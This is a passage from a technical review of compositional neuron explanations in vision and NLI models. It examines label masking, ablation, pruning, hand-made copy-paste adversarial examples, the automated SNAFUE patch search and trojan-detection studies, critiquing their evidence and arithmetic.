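| Formula whose length detection accuracy decides | −0.05 | 0.53 |

On the union, the gap is much smaller. For formulas of up to three concepts, the correlation is 0.33 for detection accuracy and 0.27 for IoU. As formulas grow to ten concepts, the correlation generally falls for detection accuracy and rises for IoU, but it remains higher for detection accuracy.

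Makinwa and colleagues conclude that detection accuracy better reflects how concepts contribute to correct predictions. But differences in how easy the classes are could also explain this result. If the network handles airport terminals well, its airport-terminal neuron will fire in nearly all pictures of them, and the network will classify nearly all of them correctly. Detection accuracy and model accuracy would then both measure how easy the class is. The effect should be strongest for single labels, which are mostly scenes according to La Rosa and colleagues, and weaker for formulas that mix several classes with OR. The figures show this pattern. La Rosa and colleagues list the correlation between IoU and model accuracy as a possible statistic, but note that it doesn't directly measure the quality of an explanation.

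### Does the concept make the neuron fire?

These correlations don't show that a concept affects a neuron or that the neuron affects the answer. Mu and Andreas warn against relying too heavily on their explanations as causal proof that a model encodes a concept. They add that a missing explanation doesn't prove that the model lacks the concept, since the concept may be spread over several neurons or absent from the annotations.

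La Rosa and colleagues introduced a test of the link from concept to neuron in 2023, called label masking:

1. Run the network on a picture and record the neuron's activations at the positions where it fires in the chosen range.
2. Hide everything in the picture except the region where the formula is true, and run the network again.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between the old and new activations at the positions from step 1, and average it over the images.

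A high score should mean that the concept alone is enough to produce the neuron's usual response. On the ResNet-18 trained on scenes, single labels scored 0.62 and formulas of up to three concepts scored 0.57. The formulas for the five activation ranges averaged 0.61. By this test, then, formulas are no better than single labels. The scores for other networks are lower:

| Network | Single label | Formula | Average over five ranges |
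|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, scenes | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| DenseNet-161, scenes | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

The test has a basic weakness because cosine similarity doesn't measure how strongly a neuron responds. If a neuron's activations at three positions fall from 10, 9 and 8 to 1, 0.9 and 0.8, the similarity is still 1, although the neuron responds only a tenth as strongly. La Rosa and colleagues also tried a version based on absolute differences, but its scores varied widely and were hard to compare between neurons.

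The choice of images also affects the average. The published definition averages over all images where the neuron fires, but the firing overlaps the formula in only 14% of them. Even with perfect scores, this 14% could contribute at most 0.14 of the 0.57, so most of the score would come from images in which the concept is absent or lies outside the region where the neuron fires.

If the program instead skips images without the concept, scene labels have an automatic advantage because they cover the whole picture, so step 2 hides nothing and the activations stay the same. Single labels scored only 0.28 and formulas 0.26 on Pascal, a probing dataset without scene labels, which is consistent with this. A stronger test would compare activation strength and also hide the concept while leaving the rest of the picture visible.

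### Removing neurons

Ablation, or switching a neuron off, tests whether that neuron affects the model's answer. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) lists ablation as one of two techniques that use causal relations to select neurons. The experiments that relate ablation to IoU use single labels.

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed neurons one at a time from AlexNet and ResNet-18. Removing a neuron that responds to beds lowered AlexNet's accuracy over 365 scene classes only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for youth hostels and 15% for bedrooms. In the scene-trained AlexNet, removing a neuron with a higher IoU tended to reduce overall accuracy less but reduce accuracy on the worst-affected class more. Average accuracy over all classes can therefore hide a well-explained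 neuron's effect on individual classes.

The labels also helped to predict which class would lose the most accuracy. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on neurons from three copies of AlexNet, using each neuron's IoU with all 1,198 concepts. For neurons from two other copies, it predicted the most affected class correctly 38.7% of the time, out of 365 classes. This is much better evidence than the correlation with model accuracy that labels are informative about a neuron's role, although some of the concepts are themselves scene classes.

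Bau and colleagues found in 2020 that each class in a VGG-16 depends on few neurons. Removing a class's 20 most important neurons, out of 512, lowered the network's accuracy at separating that class from the others to 53.0% on average, where guessing gives 50%. Removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6%. Neurons that ranked among the four most important for many classes also had a higher IoU than those that did so for one class or none.

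### Pruning

Pruning removes parts of a network that seem unnecessary. Mu and Andreas asked whether pruning mainly removes the neurons their method identifies as lower quality, and Makinwa and colleagues asked whether detection accuracy could guide pruning. No published study seems to have ablated or pruned neurons based on how well their formulas fit, but several have examined related questions with other kinds of explanation.

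Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, removed individual weights from a ResNet-50, 20% at a time, and retrained the network from an early stage after each round. The number of neurons whose best label had an IoU above 0.05 stayed about the same until fewer than 16.8% of the weights were left, when accuracy also began to fall. With 89% of the weights gone, nearly 80% of the neurons originally above that threshold were still above it, and about 70% of those had kept the same label. Pruning weights therefore didn't make the network more or less interpretable until it reduced accuracy. But this method leaves every neuron in place, so it can't show whether badly explained neurons could be removed without reducing accuracy.

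*Concept-Monitor* (2023) reset the remaining weights to their random starting values after each round and found that the share of interpretable neurons in a late layer rose without retraining. The neurons picked up simple concepts such as colours. The formula search also returns colours as default labels for untrained networks, so this rise may be only weak evidence of useful concepts.

*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) comes closer by removing whole neurons based on free-text descriptions. The network was a ResNet-18 for aerial photographs, and a neuron counted as uninterpretable if its description resembled no other neuron's. A new classifier was then trained to predict the type of land from the remaining neurons' outputs.

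| Layer | Neurons removed | Accuracy after removing "uninterpretable" neurons | Accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 71.6% | – |
| 1 | 23% | 71.1% | 69.3% |
| 2 | 50% | 71.5% | 69.0% |
| 3 | 27% | 71.8% | 70.1% |
| 4 | 59% | 72.0% | 70.0% |
| 5 | 56% | 71.8% | 71.0% |

The advantage over random removal is consistent but small, and the retrained classifier can compensate for lost neurons. The selection rule is also a poor measure of interpretability, because a neuron with a unique description may be easy to understand. Mu and Andreas treat unique formulas as a sign of specialization. The experiment may instead show that a network can do without neurons that have unusual descriptions.

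Another experiment in the same paper shows that a neuron's description reveals little about how much the model relies on it. In a ResNet-50 trained on satellite images, 42% of the neurons in one layer had descriptions related to fishing, and removing them did not change accuracy on any of the ten classes. Removing the 30% described as responding to pink or purple lowered average accuracy from 95.3% to 24.3%.

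A direct test of the 2020 question would be to remove equal numbers of neurons with high and low formula IoU, matched for how often they fire and how large their weights are, and then measure accuracy for each class without retraining, so that the rest of the network can't adapt. For the NLI model, the test should use sentence pairs on which the shortcuts fail. If the well-explained neurons are harmful shortcuts, removing them should make the model more accurate on those pairs.

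## Can a formula be used to build inputs that fool a classifier?

If a formula describes a neuron correctly, it should help predict how editing the input changes the model's answer. For example, if a neuron fires on ice and raises the score for "clean room", then adding ice to a picture should make that answer more likely. Mu and Andreas edited pictures and sentences by hand in this way and called the results "copy-paste" adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model give a wrong answer. Standard adversarial examples change many pixels by amounts too small to see, whereas a copy-paste example contains an ordinary object or word that anyone can notice.

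### From a formula to an edited picture

The neurons that Mu and Andreas explained feed directly into the output, so each has one weight for every class. Their reasoning goes as follows:

1. Pick a class and find the neurons with the largest weights for it.
2. Read the formulas of those neurons.
3. Look for a part of a formula that has nothing to do with the class.
4. Paste that thing into a picture of another scene to move the prediction towards the class, or remove it from a picture of the class to move the prediction away.

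Many of the connections they found are sensible. Neurons for water and foliage support "swimming hole", and neurons for houses and staircases support "fire escape". But one of the main neurons for "clean room" has the formula "martial arts gym OR ice OR fountain", and it also detects igloos. Mu and Andreas therefore pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, and the ResNet-18's prediction changed from "corridor" to "clean room".

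### When does the top class change?

The ResNet-18 averages the 49 values in each neuron's activation map. The score of a class is the sum of these averages, each multiplied by the neuron's weight for that class, plus a constant. If an edit changes the average activation of each neuron by Δ, then

change in a class's score = sum of (weight × Δ) over all neurons

A new class overtakes the old one when its score rises, relative to the old one's, by more than the original gap between them.

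Suppose a picture of a corridor scores 9.0 for "corridor" and 8.0 for "clean room". Suppose also that adding an igloo to the picture raises one neuron's average activation from 0.5 to 4.0, and that the neuron's weight is 0.34 for "clean room" and 0.02 for "corridor".

| Class | Score before | Weight × Δ | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 9.0 | 0.02 × 3.5 = 0.07 | 9.07 |
| clean room | 8.0 | 0.34 × 3.5 = 1.19 | 9.19 |

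The answer changes to "clean room". With these weights, the activation has to rise by more than 1.0/(0.34 − 0.02), or about 3.1. The scores and activations are invented, but the weight of 0.34 is realistic. In slides for a talk, Mu and Andreas give weights of 0.32 to 0.34 for the main "clean room" neurons, and 0.26 to 0.57 for all the neurons they show in their four examples.

The sum covers all neurons, and a pasted object affects many of them. The object also hides part of the original picture. If the igloo covers the far end of the corridor, the "corridor" score may fall by more than 1.0, which would change the answer even if the igloo neuron did not activate.

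### Four edited scenes

Mu and Andreas tested each picture on four networks, all trained on Places365, but had derived formulas only from the ResNet-18. Every network classified the unedited pictures correctly, and the table shows each network's predictions for the edited ones.

| Scene and edit | ResNet-18 | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming hole, water turned blue | grotto | grotto | grotto | hot spring |
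| Forest path, laundry machines added | viaduct | viaduct | viaduct | laundromat |
| Street, cradle added | fire escape | street | cradle | fire escape |
| Corridor, igloo added | clean room | alcove | igloo | corridor |

The formulas behind the second and third edits are "washer OR laundromat OR viaduct" and "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". The swimming hole edit is the only one that weakens a neuron instead of exciting it. Unit 483 fires on water that is not blue, and its firing raises the score for "swimming hole", so turning the water blue should lower that score. The formula doesn't predict which class will replace it, so "grotto" was known only after the network classified the edited image.

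On the three other networks, the edits changed 10 of the 12 predictions, but only 5 of the 12 matched the ResNet-18's new prediction. Some of the other changes are hardly mistakes, since "igloo" correctly names the object pasted into a corridor, and "laundromat" is a reasonable label for a picture with laundry machines in it.

### Dataset bias or one network's quirk?

Networks with different designs can learn the same accidental association if they are trained on the same pictures. If few swimming holes in Places365 have blue water, for instance, any network could learn to treat blue water as evidence against "swimming hole". Mu and Andreas conclude from the consistent "grotto" answers that the networks are picking up biases in the training data. Only the ResNet-18 answered "clean room" for the igloo, so they regard that association as peculiar to it.

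This is a sensible use of the comparison, but networks can also agree for another reason. The round doors on a row of washing machines look a little like a row of arches, so three networks could confuse the two even if washing machines and viaducts never appear together in the training data. Blue water may also be a real feature of grottoes. If so, the edit makes the picture more like a grotto, and the new answer is less clearly wrong. Counting blue and non-blue water in the training pictures of both classes would test the bias explanation directly.

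### Patch size and position

Mu and Andreas also varied the size and position of the pasted objects. Small objects usually didn't change the classifier's prediction. The igloo produced "clean room" quite reliably, but the cradle produced "fire escape" less reliably. The laundry machines sometimes produced a class other than "viaduct", such as the similar "aqueduct". Mu and Andreas give no percentages, and the test doesn't apply well to the swimming hole, which has no separate object to move or resize.

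Averaging over the activation map helps explain the effect of size. In the invented example, the neuron's average has to rise by 3.5. If the igloo affects 16 of the 49 positions, the activations there must rise by about 11 on average (3.5 × 49/16). If it affects only 4, they must rise by about 43 on average, which the neuron may never reach.

The igloo was the most reliable object for fooling the ResNet-18, but it did not produce "clean room" in any of the other three networks. An edit that works at many sizes and positions can therefore still depend on a quirk of a single network.

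### Edited sentences

Mu and Andreas used the same approach on their natural language inference (NLI) model. Their clearest example uses unit 39, whose formula begins with "nobody" in the hypothesis and has an IoU of 0.465. The premise is "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen", and the original hypothesis, "The ladies are cooking", follows from it. They changed the hypothesis to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking". The correct label becomes neutral, because somebody else might be cooking too, but the model predicts contradiction.

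| Unit | Edit | Right answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | Add "Nobody but" to the hypothesis | entailment → neutral | entailment → contradiction |
| 133 | Add "near a couch" to a hypothesis about women at a table | entailment → neutral | entailment → contradiction |
| 15 | Remove "while reaching down into a golf hole" from the premise | contradiction → neutral | stays contradiction |
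| 941 | Change "station" to "pool" in the premise | entailment → neutral | stays entailment |

In the first two cases, the model's answer changes when it should, but to the wrong class. The added words make the neuron's formula true, so the formula predicts that the neuron will activate. Unit 39 has a weight of 0.047 for contradiction, −0.053 for neutral and −0.117 for entailment. If its activation rose by 30, about the level other neurons in the layer reach on their strongest examples, the score for contradiction would rise by 3.0 relative to neutral and by 4.9 relative to entailment. This would multiply the odds of contradiction by about 20 against neutral and by about 140 against entailment.

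In the last two cases, the model's answer stays the same when it should change. For unit 15, the hypothesis is "A blond woman is sitting down", and the formula is true when the hypothesis contains "sitting" and the premise doesn't contain "sits". The edit affects neither condition. The formula for unit 941 depends only on words in the hypothesis, such as "inside" and "not", but the edit is in the premise. Neither formula predicts a change in its neuron, so these cases can't test whether activating the neuron changes the answer. They show only that the model doesn't change its answer when the evidence in the premise changes.

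This failure could have many causes besides unit 15 or unit 941. In their slides, Mu and Andreas cite a 2018 result by Poliak and colleagues, in which a model that saw only the hypothesis got 69% of answers right, compared with 78% for the full model and 33% for guessing. A model that can do so well without the premise may keep its answer after almost any edit to the premise.

### How predictable are the changes?

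Mu and Andreas say that their explanations let users change a model's behaviour "predictably". Their evidence is four pictures and four sentence pairs, all made by hand. They don't report how many edits they tried or how often an edit worked on other inputs. If they tried twenty objects and kept only those that worked, the published cases would look the same as if every first attempt had succeeded.

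The paper also gives only the networks' answers before and after each edit, not the targeted neurons' activations. The igloo probably excited the neuron that detects ice, but the changed answer alone doesn't prove it, because the igloo could also have changed the answer by hiding part of the corridor or exciting other neurons.

Three checks would make the claim much stronger:

- Record the targeted neuron's activation before and after the edit, and calculate how much of the change in the scores comes from it.
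- Hold that neuron at its old activation while showing the network the edited input. If the original answer returns, the neuron was necessary for the change.
- Paste an unrelated object of the same size in the same place. If a suitcase also turns the corridor into a clean room, the formula had little to do with it.

None of these checks needs a new method. With many pictures of igloos and corridors, they would also give a success rate.

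### Patches designed without formulas

Carter and colleagues had already fooled a classifier by pasting patches onto images in their 2019 work on the activation atlas. They chose the patches by studying visualisations, which are computer-generated images that show what activates parts of a network. Mu and Andreas contrast this with their own method, in which the formula contains the object's name and nobody has to guess what a generated image represents. However, a visualisation can show a pattern that no annotator has labelled.

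Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, start from the mistake they want the classifier to make. They adjust an image generator's internal activations until it produces a patch that pushes the classifier towards a chosen class on many pictures. They vary the source picture and the position of the patch during training, so the patch can't depend on one background. A person then looks at several such patches, guesses which natural object they resemble, and pastes in a photograph of that object.

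Generated patches that made a ResNet-50 mistake bees for flies contained coloured circles. The circles suggested trying a traffic light, and pasting a photograph of one into a single picture of a bee changed the answer from "bee" with 55% confidence to "fly" with 97%. A generated patch might work through a pattern that people don't notice, but an ordinary photograph of a traffic light is unlikely to contain the same pattern, so the changed answer supports the description "bee plus coloured circles looks like a fly".

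Casper and colleagues describe their selection in more detail than Mu and Andreas do. They tried at most ten natural patches for nearly every attack and tested them on 50 pictures of the source class, but print only the six with the largest effect. They call this part of their work a proof of concept.

Their method also takes the original picture into account. The patches that made the classifier label bees as flies differed from those that made it label traffic lights as flies. A formula describes a neuron the same way whatever the source picture, but the picture also affects the weighted sum of activations that determines the answer. An object that raises the score for "clean room" may raise the score for "corridor" just as much, and then the answer doesn't change.

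In a table of earlier work, Casper and colleagues list Mu and Andreas's method as neither targeted at an arbitrary class nor transferable to other networks. They are right about targeting, because a user can aim only at classes whose neurons have a suitable oddity in their formulas. But three of the four edits produced the intended answer in at least one other network, so their judgement on transfer is too harsh.

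### SNAFUE

The manual steps make it hard to measure how often such attacks work. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, automated the search with a method called SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings). They applied it to a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. For each pair of source and target classes, it works as follows:

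1. Generate 30 artificial patches that push pictures of the source class towards the target class, and keep the ten most effective.
2. Run these patches through the network and record the activations in the last layer before the output. Do the same for 265,457 natural images, which needs to happen only once for all attacks. (The sizes they list for their image sources add up to 245,457.)
3. Choose the 300 natural images whose activations are most similar to those of the artificial patches. Skip any image for which the network ranks the target class among its ten most likely answers.
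4. Paste each of the 300 into 50 pictures of the source class at random positions, and keep the ten that raise confidence in the target class most.

Step 3 compares activations across the whole layer, so the mistake doesn't have to come from a single neuron. The filter is meant to stop the search from pasting in a picture of the target class, but it sometimes fails. For example, SNAFUE chose pictures of African elephants to make the classifier mistake hippopotamuses for Indian elephants.

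Casper and colleagues define the success rate as the share of edited pictures that the network assigns to the target class, minus the share of unedited pictures it assigns to that class. They first attacked similar classes, pairing each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes with the five the network most often confused with it. They then attacked dissimilar classes by trying to make the network classify pictures of ten kinds of clothing as ten kinds of traffic-related object.

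| | Similar classes | Clothing to traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of classes | 5,000 | 100 |
| Natural patches | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Patches with a success rate of at least 50% | 3,451 (6.9%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Pairs where some patch fooled the network on at least one picture | 4,999 | 87 |

The best patch had a success rate of at least 50% for 963 of the 5,000 similar pairs. The paper gives this as 19.5%, but 963/5,000 is 19.3%. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

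For comparison, the team also cut patches from the centre of pictures of the target class and kept the same proportion of the best ones. Of these, 10.4% reached a success rate of 50%. Patches that show part of the target class therefore fool the network only somewhat more often than SNAFUE's patches do. The patches are fairly large, covering 100 by 100 pixels of a 256 by 256 picture, or about 15% of its area.

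These rates may be somewhat too high. ImageNet's validation set has 50 pictures per class, and SNAFUE seems to use the same 50 to choose the best patches and to measure their success. Testing the patches on new pictures would give a fairer estimate.

The results for dissimilar classes are the most useful for judging the hand-made examples, because a forest path doesn't look like a viaduct, though a corridor may look like a clean room. Of the patches meant to make the network mistake clothing for traffic objects, 54% worked on at least one picture, but only one in 1,000 worked on half of the pictures. A single edited picture is therefore very weak evidence that an edit works in general. The laundry machines might make the network mistake most forest paths for viaducts, or only a few.

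SNAFUE also found patches for all nine earlier copy-paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers that the team knew of. Three came from Carter and colleagues, three from the 2021 work on generated patches, and three from the work that introduced the free-text method MILAN. The team left out Mu and Andreas's examples because they used networks trained on Places365, so SNAFUE was not tested on attacks based on formulas.

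Some of SNAFUE's findings resemble the two kinds of mistake in the scene experiment. Cats make the network classify envelopes as cartons, which Casper and colleagues attribute to bias in the dataset. Red cars make it predict fiddler crabs, which they attribute to the way this network represents images. But they tested only one network, so they couldn't check these explanations by comparing networks, as Mu and Andreas did.

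SNAFUE returns ten pictures without a description, so someone has to decide what they have in common. This is easy when all ten show cats. But for an attack that made the classifier mistake one dog breed for another, the patches shared brown animals, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and it was unclear which mattered. A formula provides a description from the start, and SNAFUE's last step could then test it on 50 pictures.

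### Finding planted mistakes

Mu and Andreas start by assuming that studying a class's most important neurons reveals what can trigger that class by mistake. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested a similar idea with visualisations instead of formulas. They trained a network to make 12 specific mistakes, called trojans, so that they knew the right explanation in advance. One trojan made the network classify pictures containing a fork as "cicada", and another made it classify pictures containing a smiley face as "bullfrog".

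For each of nine methods, 100 people looked at the images it produced and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The best methods were SNAFUE and two that generate patches, but no method led people to the right trigger more than half the time. Visualising ten important neurons in the layer before the output was less useful than visualising the output for the target class. Casper and colleagues suggest that a trigger usually acts through several neurons together, and that the important neurons also respond to many irrelevant things.

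This counts against searching for mistakes one neuron at a time, but their way of choosing neurons may have contributed to the result. They doubled each neuron's activation on ordinary pictures and kept the neurons that raised the target class's score most. Doubling a neuron's activation raises the score by its weight times its original activation. A neuron that fires only on forks barely activates on pictures without them, so doubling its activation changes the score very little, and this ranking can miss it. Mu and Andreas rank neurons by weight alone, which would include it.

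Casper and colleagues also argue that tools based on a dataset can't reveal mistakes caused by features that are absent from it. This limit applies to formulas when a single concept is missing, but a formula can still help reveal a mistake caused by a combination of concepts that never appear together in the dataset. For example, a reader who sees ice in a formula can think of putting an igloo in a corridor, even if no picture in the probing dataset shows both.

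The image experiments all used convolutional classifiers, mostly ResNets. They don't show whether the same edits would fool vision transformers or recent models that process both images and text. The transfer results give little reason to assume they would, since even a ResNet-50 trained on the same scenes labeled an edited image "igloo" when the ResNet-18 labeled it "clean room".
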